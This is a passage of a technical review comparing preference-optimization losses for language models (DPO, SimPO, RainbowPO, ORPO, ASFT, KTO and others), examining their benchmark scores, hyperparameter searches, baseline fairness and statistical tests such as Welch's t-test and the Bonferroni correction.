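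At α = 0 the mixture is SimPO, and at α = 1 it is LN-DPO. The best setting was α = 0.25, with β = 10 and γ = 0.1. For the pair from the first section, SimPO at these settings subtracts 0.1 from the scaled score difference, LN-DPO subtracts 0.9, and the mixture subtracts 0.3. Three quarters of that 0.3 comes from the SFT model, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of giving the ordinary reference model a quarter of its usual weight.

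The mixture scored 47.45 against 44.27 for LN-DPO. The evidence that it also beats SimPO is weaker. Another pair of runs used the same β, γ, learning rate, warm-up and number of passes, and differed only in α. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the mixture scored 48.52 and SimPO 48.40. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the mixture led by more, 63.37 to 60.90.

### Where the 28.7 points come from

RainbowPO combines length normalization, the mixed reference policy and contextual scaling. It also uses a different warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. Most of the gain from 22.92 to 51.66 doesn't depend on any of these changes.

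| Model | LC win rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 22.92 | |
| DPO, one pass | 37.95 | 15.0 |
| DPO, three passes | 41.88 | 3.9 |
| DPO, three passes, new warm-up | 43.65 | 1.8 |
| RainbowPO, three passes, new warm-up | 51.66 | 8.0 |

Plain DPO on these pairs gives 20.7 points, or 72 per cent of the total, and the changes to the loss give the other 8.0. The 3.9 points for longer training are approximate, because Zhao and colleagues don't list the settings of their one-pass baselines.

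Every run in the table used pairs labeled by ArmoRM, so the table cannot separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training on preference pairs at all. The SimPO team's switch from PairRM to ArmoRM gives a rough idea of the reward model's effect. It raised DPO's LC win rate by 7.9 points, about as much as all of RainbowPO's changes to the loss together.

The gain from the loss is even smaller against SimPO. After one pass over the training data, RainbowPO scored 48.08 and SimPO 47.96. After three passes, RainbowPO led by 51.66 to 48.40, and Zhao and colleagues say they cannot explain why it benefits more from extra training. Nearly all of that lead comes from contextual scaling, the last component added, which raised the score by 3.14 points. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it raised the score by 0.57.

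They also write that RainbowPO surpasses GPT-4 Turbo, but only its LC win rate is above 50. Its raw win rate is 47.92.

### What one-at-a-time tests can miss

The same component can help or hurt depending on what else is in the loss. These are the changes in LC win rate under GPT-4 Turbo for the three components of RainbowPO:

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to LN-DPO | Contribution to the full method (drop when removed) |
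|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | | +5.98 |
| Mixed reference policy | −1.70 | +3.18 | +1.14 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +1.65 | +3.14 |

When the three components are added to DPO one at a time, the changes in its score add up to −0.05 points. Added together, along with the new warm-up, they raise it by 9.78. A researcher who tested each component on DPO and kept only those that raised this score would have discarded two of the three. The discrepancy is only about two standard errors after allowing for the warm-up, so noise may account for some of it. But Zhao and colleagues also find that rejection sampling helps DPO slightly and hurts LN-DPO, and they conclude that mathematically separate components may not be independent in practice.

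The experiments cover six of the 21 possible pairs of the seven components, which weakens the negative results more than the positive ones. For example, no run combines the square link with length normalization, so IPO's poor result applies to the square link on summed log-ratios and might not hold for averaged ones.

Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search, tuning each new component while holding earlier choices fixed. This keeps the number of runs manageable, but the result depends on the order in which components are added, and the search can settle on a combination that a joint search would have rejected. They also used benchmark scores to choose at least some settings, so repeatedly picking the best result raises the final score.

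### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

The SimPO team had already trained most of the same losses on the same starting model, with the same prompts and the same reward model. Their LC win rates are a check on the baselines:

| Loss | SimPO team, one pass | RainbowPO team, one pass | RainbowPO team, three passes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.0 | 22.92 | |
| DPO | 48.2 | 37.95 | 43.65 |
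| IPO | 46.8 | 34.80 | |
| KTO | 34.1 | 35.61 | |
| CPO | 34.1 | 31.89 | |
| ORPO | 38.1 | 22.91 | |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.96 | 48.40 |
| RainbowPO | | 48.08 | 51.66 |

The two teams' scores aren't directly comparable, since they differ by 3 points even for the untrained model. Still, the ORPO result is hard to accept. Zhao and colleagues' ORPO model scored 0.01 points below the model it started from, while the SimPO team's ORPO model gained 12 points. This suggests that a poor setting caused the result, rather than the loss itself. The result is also odd because Zhao and colleagues' paper shows how closely ORPO's preference term resembles SimPO's. They also report that three passes usually work better for each loss, yet in the comparison of complete methods they trained only DPO, SimPO and their own method for longer.

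DPO and SimPO got better treatment, including the new warm-up, but SimPO's settings still look doubtful. The listed γ is 0.1 at β = 10, while the SimPO team used γ = 3 at the same β. If the code follows Zhao and colleagues' definition of the good policy and multiplies γ by β, the effective margin is 1, still only a third of the SimPO team's.

The claim that RainbowPO performs best among open-source algorithms for this model does not hold on published scores, because the SimPO team had published a score of 53.7 three months before RainbowPO's 51.66. The two methods' gains over each team's own score for the untrained model were effectively tied, at 28.7 points for RainbowPO and 27.7 for SimPO.

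Anyone could make the comparison much cleaner, without training anything, by scoring the SimPO team's models with RainbowPO's generation settings and judge. The team's model for each loss and its 61,800 ArmoRM-labeled pairs are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

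## Eight losses in one tuned two-stage pipeline

Zhao and colleagues' ORPO model ended up no better than the model it started from, probably because of a poor setting. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Alexey Gorbatovski and four colleagues at T-Tech reduced this kind of doubt by training models with eight losses from shared SFT models and searching for good settings for each loss. In both the first version (February 2025) and the longer ICML 2026 version, they found that pairwise losses score about the same as each other, and that pointwise losses fall behind on some models but not on others.

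### Four pairwise and four pointwise losses

The pairwise losses are DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO. The pointwise losses are new to this comparison. In the table, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios from the first section, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are ORPO's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with $p = e^{\ell/n}$.

| Pointwise loss | Formula for one pair | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), preference term | $-\log\sigma(o_w) - \log\sigma(-o_l)$ | Treats the answers as one good and one bad example. |
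| NCA (noise contrastive alignment) | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta r_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ | Pulls the chosen answer toward a fixed score and pushes the rejected one down. |
| Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) | $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \left(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Adds a separate target for each answer to a DPO-like term. |
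| APO-Zero (anchored preference optimization) | $-\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$ | Pushes hardest on answers whose log-ratio is near zero. |

Cal-DPO is a hybrid, since its first term is pairwise, but its two targets make it depend on the level of each score.

A model can reduce a pointwise loss by moving both scores together, without ranking the answers any better. Suppose it scores the chosen answer 3 and the rejected answer 2, with β = 1. The pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3-2)$, or 0.31, and the pointwise loss in ASFT's form is $-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-2)$, or 2.18. If both scores drop by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the pairwise loss stays at 0.31 because the gap is still 1, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.95.

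### Taking the SFT term out of ORPO and ASFT

ASFT, like ORPO, adds an SFT term to its preference term so that SFT and preference training happen in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues split them into the usual two stages, running SFT first and then training on the preference term alone.

Their algebraic argument is that the preference term already contains the SFT term. Since $\log\sigma(o) = \log p$ and $\log\sigma(-o) = \log(1-p)$, ASFT's preference term equals

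$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$$

and its first half is the SFT loss averaged over tokens. ORPO's preference term equals the same expression plus

$$\log\bigl[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\bigr]$$

The quantity in brackets is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so it cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot be positive. ORPO's loss therefore never exceeds ASFT's. The paper states this result for $p_w + p_l \le 1$, but it holds without that condition. For the pair in the first section, ASFT's preference term is 1.36 and ORPO's is 0.62.

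The argument works better for ASFT than for ORPO. ORPO's preference term depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-odds, so it doesn't change if both rise by the same amount, whereas an SFT term would fall. The extra term cancels the part that looks like SFT.

The experiment is more persuasive. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using its chosen answers for SFT. Each table cell gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

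| Starting model and loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with the SFT term (the original method) | 14.8 / 8.4 | 14.5 / 7.5 |
| SFT model, with the SFT term | 13.4 / 7.7 | 11.4 / 7.5 |
| SFT model, preference term only | 24.1 / 15.3 | 16.4 / 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 when trained from the same SFT model. Adding an SFT stage did not help ORPO as long as its loss kept the SFT term, and removing that term raised its score by 10.7 points. The gain from removing the term agrees with the SimPO and RainbowPO experiments, in which an SFT term lowered chat scores. The lack of benefit from the added SFT stage conflicts with Meng and colleagues' report that the original ORPO loss worked better from an SFT model.

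The one-stage scores may be too low, however. The best one-stage ORPO run used the highest learning rate in its grid, 1e-5, and the highest λ, 1.0. The run that kept the SFT term after an SFT stage also did best at the highest learning rate tried. A wider search might have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it.

The SFT stage doesn't have to be large. In a separate test, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on 1 to 100 per cent of UltraChat and applied every loss to each model. With 10 per cent of the data, about 21,000 examples, the losses reached at least 95 per cent of their full-data scores. Below 5 per cent, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. The researchers reused the hyperparameters tuned on the full dataset, so the results with little data may understate how well some losses can perform.

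### Giving ORPO and ASFT a β

The second change was to multiply the log-odds by β inside the sigmoid, which makes ORPO's preference term $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w - \beta o_l)$. Setting β = 1 gives the original losses.

β controls how evenly training treats easy and hard pairs. Take two pairs with log-odds differences of 0.5 and 2. At β = 1, the first gets 3.2 times as much weight as the second, because the model already separates the second well. At β = 0.5, it gets only 1.6 times as much.

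On Llama 3.1 8B, this time with SFT on UltraChat, tuning β raised ORPO's LC win rate by 3.46 points to 28.3 (best β = 0.5) and ASFT's by 8.27 points to 20.8 (best β = 0.1). The losses must therefore have scored about 24.8 and 12.6 at β = 1. On a summarization task, tuning raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

A gain from tuning can never be negative, because the search includes the original value. That matters most for ORPO, whose gain comes from a single configuration. Its best run scored 28.3, while its next two averaged 24.4, no better than the untuned loss. ASFT's gain is too large to come only from picking the best run.

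The first version also includes a theorem that ORPO's gradient points in the same direction for every β. This is true for a single pair, but training averages over many pairs, and β changes each pair's weight in the average. If the theorem held for a whole batch, β would only rescale the gradient, and Adam would cancel most of that rescaling. The ICML version drops the theorem.

### The search for each loss

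For the main chat comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, with batches of 128 pairs and one pass through the data. They planned at least six values of β and four learning rates (3e-7, 5e-7, 7e-7 and 1e-6) for each loss. The actual number of configurations for Llama 3.1 8B varied:

| Loss | Range of β | Configurations | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
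| DPO | 0.001 to 0.1 | 18 | 0.003 |
| IPO | 0.0007 to 0.1 | 18 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | 0.05 to 5 | 7 | 1.0 |
| ORPO | 0.05 to 2 | 24 | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | 0.001 to 0.2 | 28 | 0.003 |
| NCA | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 36 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005 to 0.003 | 24 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | 0.05 to 2 | 24 | 0.1 |

The counts are correct only if they ran every combination they describe. They skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO after seeing scores fall as the rate dropped. For SimPO they used one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, both from the SimPO paper. SimPO therefore had the smallest search here, whereas in its own paper it tied with R-DPO for the largest.

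Each method's published AlpacaEval 2 score is the highest in its grid, which shows that they chose the configurations by that score. This inflates every score a little, and NCA's the most. It cannot explain why the pointwise losses did worse than the pairwise ones, because the pointwise losses had more configurations on average.

The search cost about 651 GPU-days for all experiments, and one run took three to six hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

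### Scores on summaries, chat and math

The chat columns give the LC win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate. The summary column gives the share of 500 Reddit posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the one in the validation data. The math columns give the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Math, Qwen 2.5 7B | Math, Qwen 2.5 14B |
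|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 / 6.8 | 26.8 / 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 / 6.8 | 28.2 / 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 / 6.4 | 27.7 / 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 / 6.6 | 28.3 / 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 / 6.0 | 23.2 / 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 / 5.1 | 23.2 / 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
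| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 / 4.8 | 23.2 / 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 / 5.1 | 20.8 / 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The summarization task is too easy to show clear differences between the losses. Seven of the eight win between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent of the time, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points because it is measured on 500 posts.

On the 3B chat model, the LC win rates are within 1.1 points of each other. The pairwise losses do slightly better on Arena-Hard.

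The two groups separate on the 8B model, where every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss by at least 3.6 points on LC win rate and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. The four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of each other on LC win rate.

On Mistral 7B, trained on the same two datasets, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on all three measures (LC, raw and Arena-Hard). Some margins were small, such as SimPO's LC win rate of 23.1 against Cal-DPO's 22.5. IPO had the best LC win rate, 24.5, but it scored 15.9 on Arena-Hard against SimPO's 22.3, and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

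The error listed for the raw win rate is a better guide than the one listed for the LC win rate, as it was with Zhao and colleagues' scores. For IPO on Mistral, Gorbatovski and colleagues list an error of 1.29 for the raw win rate and an implausible 0.06 for the LC win rate.

The math experiments use Qwen 2.5 models trained on about 53,000 preference pairs of worked solutions. A program checks the answers, so no judge is needed. Results are averaged over four random seeds, which seem to be seeds for generating answers rather than for training. At 7B the scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlap, with the pairwise SimPO behind the pointwise Cal-DPO and ASFT. At 14B every pairwise loss has a higher average across benchmarks than every pointwise loss, by as little as 0.5 points in one case. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the pairwise losses score 54.2 to 55.0 and the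 pointwise ones 50.3 to 51.2. But on GSM8K, which has easier word problems, Cal-DPO scores highest of all eight, at 87.6 against 87.3 for DPO.

The best settings differed greatly between tasks. DPO's best β rose from 0.003 for chat at 8B to 0.1 for math at 7B, while ORPO's fell from 0.5 to 0.001. SimPO did best in math at β = 20, the highest value in its grid, so its weak math scores may partly be due to not testing higher values. Reusing the best chat settings for math would have meant comparing badly tuned losses.

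### The same datasets in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base set-up also used an 8B base model, UltraChat and UltraFeedback, with the same batch size and one pass through the data, but it produced a very different ranking.

| Loss | SimPO paper, Llama 3 8B | Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Change in LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.2 / 3.3 | 10.3 / 2.6 | +4.1 |
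| DPO | 18.2 / 15.9 | 26.8 / 19.0 | +8.6 |
| IPO | 14.4 / 17.8 | 28.2 / 19.1 | +13.8 |
| ORPO | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.3 / 20.9 | +16.1 |
| SimPO | 22.0 / 23.4 | 27.7 / 21.5 | +5.7 |

In the SimPO paper, IPO and ORPO trailed DPO by 3.8 and 6.0 points on LC win rate. In this pipeline, both lead DPO by 1.4 points. SimPO's lead over DPO drops from 3.8 points to 0.8.

Part of the change comes from the base model, since the Llama 3.1 SFT model scored 4.1 points higher than the Llama 3 one before any preference training. The two teams also trained their own SFT models and may have used different versions of the judge. None of these differences obviously favors one loss over another, so they don't explain why IPO gained 14 points and SimPO only 6.

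The grids are a better explanation for IPO. Meng and colleagues tried no IPO value below 0.01, and the best value here was 0.001, the same as in Zhao and colleagues' search. DPO's best value here, 0.003, was also below the lowest in Meng and colleagues' grid, 0.01. SimPO's best settings here (β = 1, γ = 0.5, a learning rate of 6e-7) are close to those in its own paper (β = 2, γ = 1, the same learning rate), so there was less to gain from a new search.

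IPO's results are easier to compare on Mistral, because both teams started from a Mistral 7B base model and their SFT models scored about the same, 8.4 in the SimPO paper and 6.9 here. IPO's LC win rate was 11.8 in the SimPO paper and 24.5 here, while SimPO's was 21.5 there and 23.1 here.

ORPO rose for another reason, which is that the version scoring 28.3 drops the published method's SFT term and adds a tuned β. Zhao and colleagues' approximation implies that this version is close to SimPO without a margin. The result shows that ORPO's odds ratio works as well as the other scoring functions, but the one-stage method still scored about 9 points below the two-stage version.

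SimPO keeps some of its advantage on Arena-Hard. It beats DPO by 2.5 points on Llama 3.1, down from 7.5 in its own paper, and has the best score of all eight losses on Mistral. The lead on Llama is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Longer or differently formatted answers could also account for some of that lead.

### Prompt bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups to what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to all answers to one prompt. For some prompts all the answers score high, and for others they all score low. This average doesn't show which answer is better.

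They prove that a pairwise loss does not directly push this average up or down, because its pushes on the chosen and rejected answers' scores are equal and opposite for every prompt. The pushes from a pointwise loss generally don't cancel. In the example above, with scores of 3 and 2, the pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up with a weight of 0.05 and the rejected answer's score down with a weight of 0.88, so the net push on the prompt's average is downward.

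The hypothesis is that a model has limited capacity, and a pointwise loss uses some of it to remove the prompt averages instead of ranking hard pairs. Both types of loss should then perform alike when the task is very hard, because the model can do neither job well, and when it is very easy, because the model has capacity for both. Pairwise losses should do better on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

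A toy experiment fits this pattern. Tiny neural networks were trained to rank 2,000 pairs of numbers, and one condition added a constant of 0.9 to both scores for about half of the prompts. Without the constant, all losses ranked equally well at every network size. With it, the two types of loss performed equally well in networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better at three, and the difference disappeared above four. Results are averaged over 1,000 random seeds.

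The evidence from language models is thinner. It consists of measurements of how much of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts. At 8B that share was higher after pairwise training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the results for the 3B models were mixed. This shows that pointwise losses remove prompt averages, but not that removing them lowers accuracy.

They also had no independent measure of task difficulty. They call the 8B chat task intermediate and the 3B chat task hard, largely because the gap appeared in one and not the other. A stronger test would train a much larger model on UltraFeedback, where pointwise losses should catch up if the hypothesis is right. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size on the math task.

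The first version also includes a theorem that, as β approaches zero, the gradients of NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero for a given pair approach the same direction as DPO's. The theorem also covers SimPO, but the proof overlooks SimPO's division by length, which changes the direction whenever the two answers differ in length. At 8B, the three pointwise losses did best at β values of 0.003 or less, all with the same learning rate, and their LC win rates were 23.15, 23.21 and 23.19. Such close results suggest that tuning had made them nearly the same loss, one that keeps pushing on every pair with almost constant strength. Larger values of β, which would let training ease off on easy pairs, seem to have hurt the pointwise losses, possibly because of prompt bias.

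### Changing only the ranking type

Comparing the four pairwise losses with the four pointwise ones mixes several differences, because the losses use different scores, only some divide by length, and Cal-DPO has an extra pairwise term. The cleanest test keeps the score the same and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT form one such pair because both use log-odds. For math, Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more such pairs, one from the score in *AlphaPO* and one from a score in f-DPO, which generalizes DPO to other measures of distance from the reference model.

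| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version wins all six times, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and 0.9 to 2.4 at 14B.

The comparisons in the last two rows are less fair than they look, because both scores are always negative at the settings used here. A pointwise loss trains the chosen answer to have a positive score, so its first term can never fall below $\log 2$ here. This handicaps the pointwise version whether or not the prompts have different averages. The log-odds row doesn't have this problem, and it shows a 2-point gap in math at 14B and a 7.4-point gap in chat at 8B.

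The table also suggests that the choice of score is secondary to the ranking type only among scores that work reasonably well. At 14B, the pairwise f-DPO loss reaches 28.4, which is 4.4 points below DPO and lower than every pointwise loss built on another score. The forward KL score it uses was already known to be weak, but the result shows that a bad score can hurt results more than the wrong ranking type.

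### What the permutation test can show

The ICML version adds a significance test. Gorbatovski and colleagues subtracted the pointwise losses' average score from the pairwise losses' average score, then calculated this difference for all 70 ways of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four. The p-value is the share of the 70 splits with a difference at least as large as the real one.

| Measure | 3B: difference (p) | 8B: difference (p) |
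|---|---|---|
| LC win rate | 0.49 (0.057) | 5.13 (0.014) |
| Raw win rate | 1.51 (0.014) | 7.36 (0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 (0.014) | 4.85 (0.014) |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 (0.443) | 0.25 (0.014) |

The smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, as they note. The test reaches it exactly when the four pairwise losses take the top four places, whatever the margin, so the 3B model gets the same p-value for a 1.4-point difference as the 8B model does for 4.85. A two-sided test would give 0.029.

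All four rows cover the same eight models, and the first two use the same verdicts, so the four rows are not independent confirmations either. The MT-Bench row adds a little more evidence because its judge was Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model.

The test treats each loss as one draw. If the eight losses were interchangeable, they would line up by type by chance 1 time in 70, but the test cannot rule out that these particular pointwise losses are weak for some other reason. Repeating the comparison on Mistral or Qwen would not settle this, since it would reuse the same eight losses. Adding more pointwise losses would help, and the obvious one is KTO, which the study leaves out. In the SimPO paper, KTO had a lower LC win rate than DPO in all four set-ups, which fits the pattern, though Meng and colleagues tuned it over a narrow range of β.

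Another check in the ICML version replaces each loss's best run with the average of its best three. At 8B the pairwise losses then score between 25.7 and 27.1 and the pointwise losses between 20.3 and 22.8, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on one lucky configuration per loss. The order within the pairwise group does depend on the single best runs, since ORPO falls from first to last of the four when the top three are averaged.

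### Whether the differences are a blur

The paper's argument changed between versions, though its title did not. The first version devoted most of its theory to why the losses should behave alike, with theorems about small β. It already named the ranking type as the key factor, but based on results from two Llama models, and it suggested that larger models make better use of pairwise training. Its abstract also said that the changes to ORPO and ASFT brought them level with DPO. ORPO did match DPO, but ASFT was 6 points behind. The ICML version replaces the small-β theorems with theorems on prompt bias, adds Mistral, Qwen and the significance tests, and calls the ranking type the "primary determinant of alignment quality".

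"Blur" fairly describes the four pairwise losses on LC win rate, where the margins are small and the leader changes from model to model. It doesn't describe the 8B results as a whole, where the two groups are about 5 points apart. It also fits Arena-Hard poorly, where SimPO and IPO are 6 points apart on Mistral.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also write that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". Their scores support this for the 3B chat model and for math. DPO comes first in math at both sizes, though ORPO is only 0.01 points behind at 14B. At 8B, however, DPO has the lowest LC, raw and Arena-Hard win rates of the four pairwise losses. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but ORPO's raw win rate is 28.6 against DPO's 23.7, a lead of 2.7 standard errors. ORPO is the only one of the eight losses whose raw win rate at 8B exceeds its LC win rate, which suggests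 that it wrote the longest answers. Its lead over DPO shrinks to 1.4 points after the length correction.

No loss reliably beat DPO across models and tasks. As far as the paper describes, the chat scores for each configuration come from a single training run, so a new training seed could change the order of pairwise losses that differ by only a point or two.

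## Many variants at fixed settings, with and without repeated seeds

Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days to tune and compare eight losses. Training every loss at fixed settings takes far less compute, which leaves room for more benchmarks, losses or training seeds. Saeidi and colleagues trained four losses once from each of three starting models and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Li (2026; not the Li who led the Arena-Hard paper) trained 20 losses five times each on a small model and scored them on one math test in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li's whole study of about 240 training runs took about 235 GPU-hours, or just under ten GPU-days.

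### Four losses from three starting models

Saeidi and colleagues used DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO to train three versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback: the base model, an SFT model and Mistral-Instruct, the developer's own chat model. They list a single β of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5e-7, batches of eight pairs and one pass through the data. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, which tests chat, and on twelve benchmarks with fixed right answers. Seven of the twelve cover common-sense, logical and causal reasoning, and the other five cover question answering, general knowledge, truthfulness and math.

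Each cell below gives the accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K, then the average over the seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Loss | From the SFT model | From the base model | From Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 / 66.1 | | 37.7 / 69.3 |
| DPO | 30.6 / 68.3 | 36.0 / 70.6 | 33.6 / 70.3 |
| IPO | 31.3 / 67.2 | 19.9 / 70.7 | 38.1 / 70.3 |
| KTO | 34.7 / 68.8 | 42.2 / 71.1 | 38.3 / 70.6 |
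| CPO | 27.9 / 67.0 | 34.2 / 69.1 | 38.5 / 68.0 |

KTO beats DPO on GSM8K from all three starting models, by 4.1, 6.1 and 4.7 points, which is the most consistent difference in the paper. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so these leads are between 2.2 and 3.2 standard errors, and chance in the selection of problems is unlikely to explain all three. From Mistral-Instruct, though, KTO, IPO and CPO score within half a point of each other, so DPO's low score is the outlier there.

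Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently beats the other losses in all three scenarios, but their scores don't fully support this. When training starts from Mistral-Instruct, IPO scores best on MT-Bench (7.60, against 7.51 for both KTO and DPO), and DPO scores best on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The paper also misreports DPO's reasoning average as 65.64, which is its question-answering average from another table. The seven reasoning scores average 68.29, so when training starts from the SFT model, KTO leads DPO on reasoning by 0.5 points, not 3.2.

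They also report that every loss did best on MT-Bench with 1,000 to 10,000 training pairs instead of the full 63,000. But with batches of eight, the number of updates also grew, from 125 for 1,000 pairs to about 7,900 for the full dataset. A learning rate that suits a short run may be too high for a long one, so the result doesn't show that the extra pairs were useless.

Saeidi and colleagues write that CPO outperforms GPT-4 in MT-Bench's STEM category, although CPO has the lowest overall score of the models they trained from Mistral-Instruct. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the STEM result means little.

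The main problem with the ranking is the shared β of 0.1, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did best at far lower values on an 8B chat model. KTO's lead may reflect how well each loss tolerates β = 0.1 on this data. With one run per cell, it is also unclear whether IPO's drop from the base model's score to 19.9 comes from the loss or from an unlucky run.

### Twenty losses, five seeds each

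Li wrote a framework called oxRL in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading models, feeding data and scoring. Li used it to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with each of 20 losses, including DPO. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The score is the percentage of GSM8K's test problems the model answers correctly. The model always picks its most likely next token, so its answers don't vary by chance.

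The table below shows 12 of the 20 losses. The SD column gives the standard deviation across the five seeds, and the last column gives the p-value for the difference from DPO.

| Loss | Accuracy | SD | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
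| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.45 |
| R-DPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.084 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

DPOP (DPO-Positive) adds a safeguard to DPO against the chosen answer becoming less likely, and Hinge is DPO with the hinge link function. The other eight losses scored between 45.8 and 52.6. Eleven variants finished above DPO and eight below, but Li counts only SimPO, which did worse, as significantly different from DPO statistically. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, and compares the result with a 2018 study that found the same pattern among image generators.

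These runs also measure the effect of the training seed, which is missing from the SimPO tables. The median standard deviation across seeds is 2.2 points, so two runs of the same loss with different seeds would differ by about 2.5 points on average. A paper that trained each loss once on this task could easily report a gain of that size for a loss that is no better.

### Welch's t-test and the Bonferroni correction

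ORPO's average is 4.12 points above DPO's, and Li's test asks how often two equally good losses would differ by this much through luck with seeds. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $m$ is a loss's average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores across seeds, and $n$ is its number of seeds. For ORPO and DPO, the standard error of the difference in average scores is $\sqrt{0.60^2/5 + 2.27^2/5}$, or 1.05 points, so $t$ is 3.9.

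A ratio of 3.9 would be overwhelming with hundreds of runs. With five, the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates, so large ratios turn up by chance more often. The test allows for this with a quantity called the degrees of freedom:

$$\text{df} = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\frac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \frac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

With fewer degrees of freedom, the ratio must be larger to reach a given p-value. Welch's t-test does not assume that the two losses vary equally from seed to seed, which suits this comparison because DPO's standard deviation is almost four times ORPO's. The test has 4.6 degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.013. If ORPO and DPO were equally good, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 75 tries.

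On its own, ORPO's p-value would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li ran 19 such tests. If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 62 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or 0.0026. ORPO's p-value is five times that, so it does not pass.

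### Why a failed test does not make two losses equal

The correction keeps false alarms rare but makes the test miss many real differences. Given the variation between seeds in this experiment, ORPO would have had to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected test.

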